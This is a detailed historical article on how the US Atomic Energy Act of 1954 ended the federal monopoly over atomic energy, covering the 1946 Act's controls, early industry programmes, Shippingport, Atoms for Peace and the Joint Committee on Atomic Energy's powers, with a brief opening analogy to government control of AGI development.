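# The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the End of the Federal Atomic Monopoly

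## The federal atomic monopoly created in 1946

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is the United States law that first let private companies build and own nuclear power reactors, under federal licence. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it on 30 August 1954. It replaced a 1946 act that had kept nearly the whole field in government hands, including the material that fuels reactors and bombs, the plants that make it, and most of the knowledge about both. Under the new law, the government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons and, for the time being, its ownership of reactor fuel. The episode also bears on AI policy. A government might one day take sole charge of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can, and it would then have to decide whether and how to let private firms back in.

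### Fission, fuel and bombs

A reactor and an atomic bomb both get their energy from fission. When the nucleus of certain heavy atoms absorbs a neutron, it splits, releasing a large amount of energy and, on average, more than two neutrons. If at least one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction. According to *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), one pound of completely fissioned uranium-235 yields about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat.

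Uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, engineers turned uranium into a gas and forced it through thin, porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often than heavier ones, so each barrier enriches the gas only a little, and the plant needed hundreds of stages. The alternative is to make another element, plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 captures neutrons in a reactor. Plutonium fissions readily, and chemists can separate it from the remaining uranium.

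A reactor holds a chain reaction steady. Its core contains fuel rods with a moderator between them, often water or graphite, which slows the neutrons because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. Control rods absorb neutrons, and operators push them in to stop the reaction or draw them out to restart it. A coolant carries off the heat. In a power station, that heat boils water, and the steam drives a turbine, much as in a coal plant.

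Electricity and weapons production overlap at two points in this chain. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if its operators enrich the uranium further. A reactor that runs on natural or lightly enriched uranium also inevitably turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium. The Army built the three wartime reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium and used water from the Columbia River to carry away the heat. A power company would want the heat but would also produce plutonium. Congress in 1946 therefore had no easy way to open civilian reactors to private industry while keeping bomb material under government control.

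### From the Army to a civilian commission

The Manhattan Project, the wartime Army programme that built the first atomic bombs, left the government owning a nuclear industry. Oak Ridge enriched uranium. Hanford made plutonium in reactors and purified it in chemical plants on the same site. Scientists at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons, and a University of Chicago laboratory, later renamed Argonne, studied reactors. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, hoped to hand it over soon after the war, but Congress took almost a year to agree on a law. In the meantime, the project lost staff and put off construction it needed.

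Most of the dispute was about the military's role. The first bill, which the War Department drafted and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945, would have placed a powerful administrator, who could be a serving military officer, under a part-time commission. Many of the scientists who had worked on the bomb objected to this and to the bill's prison terms for breaches of secrecy. Mazuzan and Walker judged that the bill implied military control, though on paper it provided for civilian direction. The Senate responded by creating a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, who introduced a rival bill that December.

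McMahon's bill was fairly liberal at first, but members of Congress who feared for atomic secrets tightened it after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The section headed "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". The Senate passed the bill by voice vote in June, the House followed in July by 265 votes to 79, and President Harry Truman signed the compromise text on 1 August 1946. The act gave the armed forces a Military Liaison Committee, which could take a disagreement to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy and, if either secretary concurred, to the President.

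The quarrel ended in favor of a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The President appointed its five full-time members with the Senate's consent, eventually for staggered five-year terms. He also chose the chairman and appointed a general manager to run daily operations. A General Advisory Committee of nine civilians gave scientific and technical advice, and a Joint Committee of Congress supervised the program. The first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity producer in the South. The physicist Robert Bacher was the only scientist among the first five commissioners. Another commissioner, the investment banker Lewis Strauss, left in 1950 and returned as chairman in 1953, in time to help make the new law.

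The AEC took over the Army's plants on 30 December 1946, according to Mazuzan and Walker, or on 1 January 1947, according to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (1983).

Control of atomic energy remained strict under civilian management. Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers resisting big government, championed a complete government monopoly of a new industry. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to the programme's wartime origins and to anxiety about the Soviet Union. In addition, no private atomic industry existed in 1946 that the monopoly could harm.

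### The separate controls

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) created the monopoly through several controls, each with its own rules and exceptions. Later legislators could loosen one without changing the others.

First, Section 5 made the AEC the owner of all "fissionable material" in the country, a term that covered plutonium, uranium enriched in uranium-235, and anything else the AEC might add. The AEC could distribute the material for research, medical therapy or licensed uses, though never in quantities large enough for a weapon, and it still owned what it distributed. Private parties could mine and own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to transfer it once it had left the ground.

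Section 4 made the AEC the exclusive owner of every facility for producing fissionable material, except research equipment that could not produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The definition of a production facility included any equipment "capable of such production". It therefore covered large uranium-fuelled reactors, which produce fissionable material even when their owners want only electricity.

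In section 10, Congress created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which covered the production of power as well as weapons. In section 11, it banned patents on inventions useful solely for weapons or for making fissionable material, and limited other patents.

Section 10 of the 1946 Act barred any exchange of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared by joint resolution that effective international safeguards existed. Section 5 forbade the AEC to supply fissionable material to foreign governments and forbade private persons to import it, export it or help produce it abroad.

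A separate section of the 1946 Act covered weapons. Unless the President directed the armed forces to make them, only the AEC could do so, and it needed the President's express consent at least once a year. Anyone who wilfully produced or held fissionable material without authority risked five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, and a jury could recommend death if the person did it to injure the United States.

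Histories of the period also use "monopoly" for the four years when only the United States had the bomb. Buck, for example, writes that the Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly of nuclear weapons. The test did not change the 1946 Act, whose controls bound American citizens and companies. If anything, it delayed the relaxation of those controls. In August 1949, the month of the test, the AEC had allowed a private committee under Philip Sporn, the president of a utility company, to examine secret information on power reactors. Military demands then pushed aside the question of industry's role. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the Korean War began that summer, and in October the AEC started a three-year expansion of its plants that cost three billion dollars. By 1953, in Buck's account, the production complex served almost entirely military purposes.

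### Private firms inside the monopoly

The government owned the plants but hired companies and universities to run them. The Army had begun this arrangement during the war, and the AEC kept it. General Electric took over Hanford from the chemical company Du Pont in 1946. Union Carbide operated the enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos. When the AEC later built new reactors at Savannah River, South Carolina, it brought Du Pont back to operate them. Buck points out that the government had previously used such a system only in national emergencies.

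The law did not require the AEC to keep the contractors, but the agency had little choice. The scientists, engineers and technicians already worked for them, and hiring all these people directly would have caused long delays. According to Mazuzan and Walker, none of the commissioners felt strongly that the government should run the plants itself. The two historians also consider the decision significant because, with private ownership forbidden, contracts were the only practical way for at least part of American industry to learn the basics of the technology.

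General Electric, however, owned neither the Hanford reactors nor the plutonium they produced. Under section 4, production contractors worked in AEC-owned facilities, needed permission to subcontract, and had to submit reports and accept frequent inspections. They also had to agree in writing not to give employees access to Restricted Data until the Federal Bureau of Investigation had investigated them and the AEC had cleared them.

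The 1946 act allowed some private ownership. The research exception in section 4 left room for a small private reactor, though its fuel would still have belonged to the government. A firm could also own ordinary machinery that made no fissionable material. The AEC used this provision in 1953 when it planned the country's first large demonstration power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Westinghouse would design the reactor and the AEC would own it. The Duquesne Light Company, a utility, would own the turbine and generating equipment, operate the station, and pay the AEC for steam.

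The contractors also acquired a trained workforce, which no clause on title could cover. A company with eight years at Hanford knew things about reactors that an outside utility did not know and could not lawfully learn unless the AEC gave it access. In 1954, Congress argued over how to stop these firms from turning their publicly funded head start into a monopoly of their own.

### The route to civilian licences

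Congress expected the 1946 arrangements to change. It wrote in section 1 that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would be "subject to revision from time to time". The same section lists "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among the aims of national policy. That aim was in tension with a state monopoly, and advocates of private atomic power could later cite it.

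Section 7 set out a procedure for licensing civilian uses of atomic energy. Once the AEC judged that an industrial or commercial use had become "of practical value", it had to write a report for the President giving the facts, estimating the social, political, economic and international effects, and recommending any further legislation. The President would send the report to Congress with his own recommendations. The AEC could issue licences once Congress had been in session for ninety more days, unless Congress had passed a law forbidding it.

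Licences had to be non-exclusive, fixed-term and revocable. A licensee had to meet safety standards and share technical data that might help others enter the field. Where a licence might foster a monopoly, the AEC had to refuse it or attach conditions, in consultation with the Attorney General.

So a legal path to private atomic energy existed from 1946, but Congress still rewrote the law. The AEC gave one reason in a policy statement of May 1953, which *Industrial Atomic Power*, an article in the July 1953 issue of *Physics Today*, printed in full. The AEC wanted nuclear plants that could cover their costs without selling plutonium to the government for weapons, and it expected these to take several more years to develop. It therefore concluded that the time for a section 7 report was "not yet at hand". Studies by four groups of companies, which the AEC released a few days later, supported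 this view of the economics. All four groups thought a reactor that made both power and plutonium was technically feasible, but none thought that anyone could soon build one that would cover its costs from electricity alone.

Someone had to build reactors of a useful size to show that atomic power had practical value. Research needed no licence under section 7, but section 4 reserved to the government any reactor that could make enough plutonium for a bomb in a reasonable time, so private firms could not own the plants that might have demonstrated this value. The AEC therefore asked Congress for interim legislation to let others own and operate power reactors before the technology was proven, and sent a draft bill with its statement.

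Section 7 contained a second, apparently more serious obstacle. The AEC could not license any activity that also produced fissionable material, "except as provided in sections 3 and 4", which covered research and government production. A uranium-fuelled power reactor produces plutonium as it runs. Read literally, section 7 could therefore never have authorised an ordinary private power station, even after a favourable AEC report and the ninety-day wait. A reactor burning almost pure uranium-235 would have made very little plutonium and might have qualified more easily, but the weapons programme had priority for that material. The procedure suited uses of atomic energy that consumed fissionable material without making more. To allow commercial electricity, Congress had to change section 4 as well.

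A licence would not have changed the other controls either. Eisenhower wanted to share certain atomic information with allies, and the 1946 rules on secrecy and foreign exchange stood in the way regardless of what happened to power reactors. In February 1954 he asked Congress to change the rules on both information sharing and power reactors. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) described the result as a modernised version of the 1946 law. Congress had passed the new Act as an amendment to the old one, replacing its entire text.

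## Why the government chose to open atomic power to industry

Pressure to change the 1946 Act built up inside and outside the government. Several senior AEC officials believed that private industry was best placed to develop power reactors, and the agency looked into civilian uses alongside its military reactor work. Manufacturers and electric utilities wanted to know whether an atomic power business was possible, but the secrecy rules kept them from finding out. Neither group made much progress before 1950, because uranium was scarce and weapons had priority.

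### Companies inside the security barrier

David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, took a first step toward involving industry in a speech to the Economics Club of Detroit in October 1947. He said that atomic power was far in the future and that secrecy still ruled out any private initiative, but he announced an Industrial Advisory Group whose members could survey the AEC's classified work for commercial possibilities. After a year, the group, led by Detroit Edison Company president James W. Parker, recommended that the AEC publish more technical information and put its staff and contractors in closer touch with industry. Mazuzan and Walker suspect that the report mattered less than the access, because influential executives now knew what the AEC was doing.

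Philip Sporn, the utility president, influenced Lilienthal more than Parker's group did. His long and frequent pleas for information on reactors led to the private committee of 1949, but military demands soon cut its work short.

Lilienthal resigned in February 1950. That June, he wrote in *Collier's* that no Soviet industrial monopoly was "more completely owned by the state" than the industrial atom in America, and called for repeal of the 1946 Act. He had run the monopoly for three years, and a federal electricity producer before that, so it was hard to dismiss him as a spokesman for private utilities.

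At about the same time, Charles A. Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company, a close friend of Lilienthal's, proposed to the AEC that Monsanto design, build and run atomic power plants at its own expense. Each plant would produce both electricity and plutonium. Nobody expected atomic electricity to compete with coal on price, but the government needed plutonium for its growing weapons programme, and its payments for the plutonium could cover the loss on the electricity. Monsanto would also get access to secret reactor data. Detroit Edison and the Dow Chemical Company made a similar proposal that autumn.

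The AEC responded in January 1951 with the Industrial Participation Program, which was much more modest than Monsanto's proposal to build a reactor. The AEC would give security clearances to some of a company's technical staff, who could study existing reactor data and write a feasibility report. If a design looked promising, the agency would consider paying for its development.

Two more groups applied at once, one led by Commonwealth Edison of Chicago and the other made up of the Bechtel Corporation and Pacific Gas and Electric. A second round followed in 1952, and twelve groups were at work by early 1954, according to *Part IV* of an AEC progress report. The groups studied different designs. Monsanto studied a 150-megawatt reactor moderated by graphite and cooled by liquid sodium. Detroit Edison and Dow preferred a breeder, a reactor that makes more fissionable material than it consumes.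 Commonwealth Edison looked at one design cooled by helium gas and another by heavy water, and later added three more.

Most of the groups relied on plutonium sales, as Monsanto had, and some people in industry disliked the idea. *Industrial Atomic Power* records their worry that the government, the only possible buyer, would one day have all the plutonium it needed for defence. Any purchases after that would simply subsidise the owners of nuclear plants. One suggested remedy was a "close-out" payment, a sum fixed in advance that the government would owe a company if it cancelled the purchases.

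North American Aviation, an aircraft maker that had worked on reactors under AEC contract since the late 1940s, announced a design in May 1953 for a reactor that would make only power. It said it was ready to build a pilot plant for ten million dollars. Its chairman, J. H. Kindelberger, said the company was "in the market for customers" and did not intend to sell electricity itself.

### The 1952 study and the 1953 hearings

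Until 1952 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was too busy with military reactors to pay much attention to commercial ones. That summer its staff began to investigate, and by autumn they had compiled *Atomic Power and Private Enterprise*, about four hundred pages on the law, the technology, secrecy, and the roles of government and business. In an informal poll included in the volume, company executives, officials, scientists and lawyers showed strong interest in opening the field. The poll was weak evidence of what companies would spend, since executives could express interest without committing to invest. According to *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), the committee concluded that nuclear power would need administrative and financial arrangements that the existing Act did not permit.

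Eisenhower took office in January 1953 with a business-minded administration. On 31 March the National Security Council, the President's senior advisory body on defence and foreign policy, adopted competitive nuclear power as a national goal. It expected the government to keep paying for long-term research even after Congress legalised private plants. The owners would bear the financial risks of their reactors, and state authorities would gradually take on more responsibility for safety. Holl and colleagues write that Eisenhower doubted companies would take part without large subsidies, but thought their involvement would bring nuclear power sooner.

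The AEC staff's early policy drafts had the government developing atomic power with some private help, whereas Eisenhower's advisers wanted private companies to develop it with some government help. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal as AEC chairman, settled on a compromise in which both would take part, and he left open how much each would pay.

Dean took this position to the Joint Committee's public hearings, which ran from 24 June to 31 July 1953 (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *Atomic power development and private enterprise*, 1953). More than fifty people testified on behalf of forty-six companies, organisations and government agencies. They all seemed to agree that atomic power mattered to the future economy, and most said that it would not come about without government help. They wanted that help in research, investment, public safety and security. Sterling Cole, the committee's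 chairman, suggested that the AEC draw up plans for research, pilot plants and prototypes that companies could plan around. Lewis Strauss, who was about to replace Dean, closed by repeating that neither government nor industry could do the job alone.

The hearings produced wide agreement that the law should change, and almost as wide agreement that private industry would not pay the full cost. They did not settle how the government and industry would divide that cost.

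Before the hearings opened, Representative Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, objected to any atomic "giveaway" and said that the main beneficiaries of a new law would be the companies that already held AEC contracts. Dean replied in a speech on 4 June that the AEC would give nothing away and would not even sell any of its own plants. He said it would only let others own what they had built or bought with their own money. This was a fair reply on reactors and fuel, but it did not address the expertise that contractors had gained at public expense. That grievance fed the later dispute over public and private power.

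### Shippingport

While Congress held hearings, the AEC was planning a power station under the old law. The plan began with a reactor that Westinghouse was developing for an aircraft carrier at Bettis, an AEC laboratory in Pennsylvania, until the administration cancelled the project in 1953 as too expensive. The AEC proposed removing the naval features and building a civilian plant around what was left, and Eisenhower approved.

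The agency gave the job to Hyman Rickover, the naval officer who ran the submarine reactor programme. His team's land prototype had produced power in May 1953, which put its type of reactor well ahead of the alternatives. The reactor used ordinary water under high pressure as both moderator and coolant, in a closed loop that heated a second loop of water to make steam.

Some people had reservations about turning a naval project into a civilian one, and about building a full-scale station that had no chance of producing electricity at a competitive price. Most of these doubts went away when the Duquesne Light Company of Pittsburgh made its offer. Besides building and running the generating side at no cost to the government, Duquesne would provide a site on the Ohio River, contribute to the cost of the reactor, and buy the output at rates that favoured the government. The AEC told the Joint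 Committee that the offer was almost too good to believe. (Holl and colleagues write that Duquesne would buy power from the AEC. Mazuzan and Walker say steam, which fits better, since the generators were Duquesne's own.)

Under the 1946 Act, the AEC had to keep title to the reactor, and Duquesne's funding gave it no ownership share. This was about as much involvement as the Act allowed a private company. A utility could not own a whole atomic power station unless Congress changed the law.

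Cost was an obstacle as well as the law. Even with the most advanced design available, the sixty-megawatt plant cost more than private industry was willing to spend, which was another reason the AEC funded it. A new statute could lift the ban on private ownership, but it would not by itself make companies willing to pay for reactors.

Eisenhower started construction of the plant on 6 September 1954, a week after he signed the new Act. He passed a "neutron wand" over a counter, which sent a signal that started a bulldozer at the site, 1,200 miles away.

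### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower made his best-known contribution in a speech on foreign policy. He had wanted for months to tell Americans frankly what nuclear war would mean, and he became more determined after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in August 1953. The United States had first set off a device of this far more powerful kind the year before. Eisenhower's advisers wrote many drafts, but he found them all too bleak and decided to pair the warning with something hopeful. He delivered the speech, titled "Atomic Power for Peace", to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953.

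Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency. Countries with nuclear material would give the agency part of their stocks, and it would distribute the material for peaceful uses, above all for power reactors. Nobody could then use the pooled material in bombs. Eisenhower also hoped to break the deadlock in disarmament talks.

Eisenhower's motives were mixed. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech partly propaganda, and they report that he privately admitted the scheme would favour the United States because it had the larger stockpile. They also think he sincerely wanted to put atomic energy to constructive use. The scheme had a commercial side too. One official told Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the President, that atomic development abroad under American leadership would amount to an "Atomic Marshall Plan", after the aid programme that had helped to rebuild Western Europe.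 While promoting peaceful uses of atomic energy, the administration was also shifting its defence budget from conventional to nuclear forces, as Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle* points out.

The Soviet Union did not agree to the pool, and it never came into being, but the International Atomic Energy Agency was established. Governments began signing the agency's statute in October 1956, and Eisenhower asked for early approval in March 1957 in his *Special Message to the Congress Requesting Ratification of the Statute*.

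In the speech, the President had offered the world nuclear fuel and technical help, but the 1946 Act forbade the AEC to provide either. He could not keep his promise unless Congress changed the law.

### The message of 17 February 1954

Ten weeks later Eisenhower asked Congress to make the change. He called the 1946 law "inconsistent with the nuclear realities of 1954" and made two main requests, one concerning allies and the other industry. He proposed giving commanders of the North Atlantic alliance information on the use and effects of atomic weapons, but not on how to make them, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *U.S. Atom Laws*. He told reporters that afternoon that, as a commander, he had "very seriously suffered" because the Act prevented him from discussing weapons and tactics with allies (Eisenhower, 1954, *The President's News Conference*).

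For industry he made five recommendations, which Davis (2013), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, sets out:

- Congress should relax the ban on owning or leasing fissionable material and the facilities that could make it.
- Private firms should be able to build, own and operate reactors under AEC licences.
- The AEC should have authority to set minimum safety and security rules for fissionable material.
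- The AEC should be able to supply licensees with special materials and services, at prices that repaid the government for their value and its expenses.
- Inventors should be able to patent more, though for a limited period the AEC would keep the power to make them license essential inventions to others.

Eisenhower wanted the new industry to develop as normally as possible and become self-sufficient. The AEC sent draft legislation to the Joint Committee at the same time.

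### The case for opening the field

Supporters of a new law argued that secrecy protected less than it once had. Congress had written the 1946 rules to preserve an American lead in weapons, but the Soviet Union had since tested an atomic bomb and, in 1953, a thermonuclear device. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld argue in *Atomic Energy Acts* that the 1953 test made extreme secrecy obsolete. Eisenhower regarded American nuclear technology as what Holl and colleagues call "wasting assets". He expected other countries to acquire the same capability in time, so he wanted the United States to get some political and commercial benefit from its lead while it still had one.

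This argument was stronger for bombs than for reactors. The Soviet tests showed that Soviet scientists could build weapons, not that they could build a profitable power station, and knowledge of reactors was also knowledge of how to make plutonium. In its policy statement of May 1953, the AEC promised to loosen its information rules for power reactors only gradually, as growing activity justified it. At the February news conference, a reporter, May Craig, asked whether it was appropriate to share atomic information and weapons with allies in political turmoil, and mentioned reports of Communists in Italian aircraft plants. Eisenhower replied that there were many kinds of atomic information and that nobody was proposing to give out any that would help an enemy, which assumed that officials could tell the kinds apart.

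Supporters also said that power reactors were nearly practical, and by 1954 they could cite some achievements. In December 1951 engineers from the Argonne laboratory had produced a token amount of electricity from an experimental breeder in Idaho. In June 1953 Dean announced that the same reactor was making plutonium at least as fast as it used up its uranium-235. The Navy launched the *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, in January 1954. Eisenhower told Congress that economic atomic power, which had seemed "very remote" in 1946, was now "clearly in sight".

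All of this showed that reactors worked, but not that they could compete with coal plants on cost, which a submarine reactor did not have to do. The four industrial groups that reported in 1953 had found no reactor that could soon cover its costs by selling electricity alone. Holl and colleagues judge that none of the AEC's reactor projects at the time of the United Nations speech promised significant civilian power within the decade. The AEC itself was not much more optimistic. Time reported in 1954 that the commissioners had told Congress to expect a few full-scale private plants before 1965, and perhaps a tenth of the country's electricity from atomic power by 1975.

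Eisenhower claimed that free enterprise would bring "the greatest efficiency and progress at the least cost to the public". He could point to the companies that were paying for most of their own reactor studies, and he saw signs that they would do much more if they could invest in reactors. But neither government nor industry had yet built a commercial reactor, so there were no costs to compare. The hearings, the National Security Council's policy and the financing of Shippingport also weakened his case, because they all implied that the government would go on paying for much of the work. Power Magazine goes further and describes the utilities of the time, used to burning cheap coal, as completely indifferent to investing in nuclear power. That is hard to reconcile with the eagerness of Detroit Edison or Duquesne. Probably many companies wanted access to the technology in case it proved important,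 but far fewer wanted to risk their shareholders' money on it.

Some supporters objected to a government monopoly over a future source of power even if it ran efficiently. The commissioners warned Congress in 1954 that continued "complete Government dominance" of atomic energy could change American society as much as the technology itself might.

The most awkward objection was that the country did not need the electricity. A presidential commission under William Paley had warned in 1952 that world shortages of fossil fuels might become serious as early as 1975, and witnesses at the 1953 hearings also spoke of long-range needs. But conventional fuels were still plentiful. Mazuzan and Walker put the American need for nuclear electricity at least a generation away, which left ample time to develop it gradually. When AEC commissioner Thomas Murray announced the full-scale power reactor in a speech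 in Chicago, Time noted in its report that neither the public nor Congress had shown much demand for atomic power.

Foreign competition made the decision urgent. Dean told the Joint Committee that losing the lead in nuclear power would be "a major setback" for the United States. Holifield spoke of the "enormous psychological advantage" the Soviet Union would gain by being first to put atomic energy to civilian use. In October 1953 Murray warned that countries short of power would drift towards the Soviet Union if it won the race. These concerns had an economic basis. Electricity cost more in many other countries than in the United States, so a reactor too expensive for Pennsylvania might already be economical overseas. In *Atomic Energy and Free Enterprise*, a speech he gave as Attorney General, Brownell (1957) explained the British and Soviet position this way and said that both countries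 had been making great headway by 1953.

It was not obvious, however, that private ownership was the way to win a race. Britain and the Soviet Union had made their progress with government programmes. Holifield, who had complained of a giveaway, was as worried about Soviet competition as anyone. In the 1954 debates, he and his fellow Democrats argued that the United States could keep its lead only if the government itself ran a strong programme of reactor development.

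## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Eisenhower's proposals of February 1954 went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, as all atomic energy bills had to. The committee rejected the administration's drafts and wrote its own bill, which also gave the committee new powers.

### One committee for two houses

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was a permanent committee of both houses of Congress that could send bills to each chamber. The House and Senate normally consider bills in separate committees, and if they pass different versions, they can appoint a temporary conference committee to settle the differences. Most joint committees are temporary and can only study a subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2004 report *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, no other permanent joint committee in modern times has had the power to legislate. The Joint Committee on Atomic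 Energy had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from either house could belong to the same party.

The eighteen members voted as one body. Ten votes carried a motion, so nine senators and a single representative could in principle outvote the other eight representatives. Once the committee had agreed on a bill, it sent identical texts and reports to both houses. If the houses still passed different versions, members of the committee also made up the conference committee. From 1958 to 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the AEC's work went to conference. The appropriations committees, which decide how much money agencies receive, were the only other committees with much say over the AEC.

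Congress created the committee by statute, in the 1946 Act, instead of through the internal rules of either house, so the AEC had a legal duty to keep it "fully and currently informed". The word "currently" mattered because the committee insisted on hearing about decisions while it could still change them. The committee also had enough staff to follow up on what it heard. It employed about twenty people when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks, and it could borrow more from the agencies it supervised.

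Nobody seems to have planned such a strong committee, and the floor debates of 1946 barely touched on it. Mazuzan and Walker think legislators wanted a way to restrain an agency they were giving so much power. Representative Clare Boothe Luce spoke for many when she complained of the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" in the bill. The idea may also have come from a wartime arrangement in which the chairmen of four congressional committees quietly approved the Manhattan Project's money and kept its secrets, as Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal suggested in a 1961 study of the committee.

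For its first three years the committee was fairly passive. Late in 1949 it began to press the AEC to expand its programmes. By 1954, after its study of private atomic power and the hearings that followed, it was ready to rewrite the law.

### Drafting the 1954 Act

AEC staff began drafting amendments in May 1953. After other agencies commented, the AEC sent the committee two bills in February 1954, one on international cooperation and security and the other on private industry. Corbin Allardice, the committee's staff director, thought one bill would be better. Sterling Cole, the chairman, later told the House that he had refused to introduce the drafts because they gave the President "rather complete, unlimited, and unrestricted authority" both at home and abroad.

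Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so the administration needed one to introduce the AEC's drafts. A member other than Cole could have done it, but under the 1946 Act the drafts would have gone back to Cole's committee, so his refusal more or less settled the matter.

Cole then wrote a single bill with Allardice, the vice-chairman Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, and the committee's counsel, George Norris Jr. Norris had worked in industry and helped most with the sections that let private companies into atomic energy. He took the licensing provisions from federal broadcasting law, and some people consider him the father of the Act. The full committee spent about five weeks on the draft, which Cole recalled reviewing "paragraph by paragraph, line by line and item by item". It had a bill by April and held closed and public hearings from 3 May to 18 June.

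The AEC now had to argue for changes to the committee's bill, and it won some of them. The committee had left out the temporary patent-sharing rule that Eisenhower had requested, and Congress added one. After Commissioner Thomas Murray objected, the committee also dropped a phrase that might have strengthened Strauss's position as AEC chairman.

The committee insisted that the government own the fuel in privately owned reactors. The AEC thought this impractical, and industry generally agreed. The committee replied that Congress would never pass a bill that let private parties own enough material to make weapons. It was better placed than the AEC to judge how Congress would vote.

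Cole's dislike of executive discretion applied mainly to the President. The finished Act left the AEC wide discretion, including full responsibility for setting safety standards for private reactors. Mazuzan and Walker attribute this to a reluctance to write overly rigid rules for a new technology. The choice was also easier for the committee because it supervised the AEC closely and had much less influence over the White House.

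### Hearings, waiting periods and money

Chapter 17 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1954) set out the committee's powers. The Department of Defense, like the AEC, now had to keep the committee fully and currently informed on atomic matters, and every other agency had to supply any atomic information it requested. The committee could subpoena witnesses and documents, classify its own papers as secret, and let its members and staff carry firearms on duty. The chairmanship, which senators had held until Cole took over in 1953, would alternate between the houses with each new Congress.

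During the first sixty days of each yearly session, the committee had to hold public or closed hearings on the "development, growth, and state of the atomic energy industry". There the new industry could report its troubles to the people who wrote its laws, and the committee could ask the AEC what it was doing about them.

The Act also obliged the AEC to lay certain decisions before the committee and wait thirty days before they took effect. Congress had first used this device in atomic law in 1951, for exchanges of secret data with other countries. In 1954 it applied the wait to four kinds of decision:

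- adding a substance to the list of "special nuclear material", the Act's new name for plutonium and enriched uranium;
- adding a substance to the list of "source material", meaning uranium and thorium before enrichment;
- signing long-term contracts for electricity to run the AEC's enrichment plants;
- agreeing to cooperate with another country or a regional defence organisation.

Before the AEC could supply a friendly country with enriched uranium for a reactor, section 123 required it to submit a proposed agreement to the President with its recommendation. The agreement had to state its terms, duration and scope. In it, the other government had to guarantee that it would maintain the agreed security safeguards, would not use the material for weapons or any other military purpose, and would keep the material and any secret data from reaching unauthorised people.

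The President then had to approve the agreement and determine in writing that it would promote the common defence and security without putting them at unreasonable risk. The agreement and the determination then went to the Joint Committee, and the thirty days began. The count ran only while Congress was in session, excluding days when either house was adjourned for more than three days, so an agreement that arrived just before a long recess could wait for months. Once the thirty days had passed, the AEC could ship the uranium.

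Section 123 gave the committee no power to reject an agreement. Power Magazine overstates the 1954 text when it writes that the committee could "nullify" proposed actions, as does the Congressional Research Service when it describes these provisions as a legislative veto, a power to cancel an executive decision without passing a law. If the committee disliked an agreement, it could question officials, complain in public, and ask Congress to pass a law against it, which the President could veto. The committee could vote to shorten or waive the wait for the two lists of materials and the electricity contracts, but not for foreign agreements.

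The thirty-day waiting period still gave the committee leverage, because the AEC would soon need something else from it. The committee's Senate members held the hearings on AEC nominees, and the committee also gained power over the AEC's budget. The 1946 Act had authorised the agency's spending permanently, so it needed only a yearly appropriation. In 1954 Congress excluded new construction and land purchases from the permanent authorisation. Each now needed a separate law, which would start in the Joint Committee. Congress widened this requirement in 1957 and in 1963 extended it to everything the AEC did. Officials who knew they would be back within the year with a building programme had good reason to settle the committee's objections during the waiting period.

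### Overseer or promoter

The best defence of the committee is that Congress might have had no informed check on the atomic programme if it had relied on its usual committees. Most of the AEC's activities before 1954 were secret, so ordinary members of Congress could not judge them. Senator Arthur Vandenberg argued in 1945 that the military would more readily trust a small committee with atomic secrets. Senator Stuart Symington's experience suggests how little legislators outside the committee learned. He served on the Armed Services Committee for eighteen years without finding out how many atomic weapons the country had or where they were. He joined the Joint Committee in 1971, reportedly to get information that the military had refused him.

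The members also had time to become experts. A seat on the committee did not count against a senator's limit on other assignments, so few members gave up their seats. Chet Holifield and Melvin Price joined in 1946 and were still on it in the early 1960s, with Holifield as chairman.

The committee could be tough on the executive. When Strauss withheld information in the mid-1950s, arguing that he was also the President's confidential adviser, Senator Clinton Anderson led a long campaign against him. Strauss declined another term in 1958. The committee agreed to confirm his successor, John McCone, only after McCone assured it that he shared its view of how to run the AEC.

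McCone's case can be read the other way, however. An overseer would want a nominee to answer its questions honestly, whereas this committee wanted one who agreed with its policy. Green and Rosenthal thought that the essence of the committee was its "positive sense of mission". Its members wanted more atomic energy, and they used their access to the AEC to get it. The Congressional Research Service lists several of the two scholars' findings from 1961:

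- The committee worked mostly by taking part in the executive's decisions before they were final, and only secondarily by passing laws.
- It refused to accept budget ceilings that ruled out projects it wanted.
- From 1957 it used authorising bills to start projects that the executive opposed.
- It settled many important questions in negotiation with officials, without public discussion or debate in Congress.

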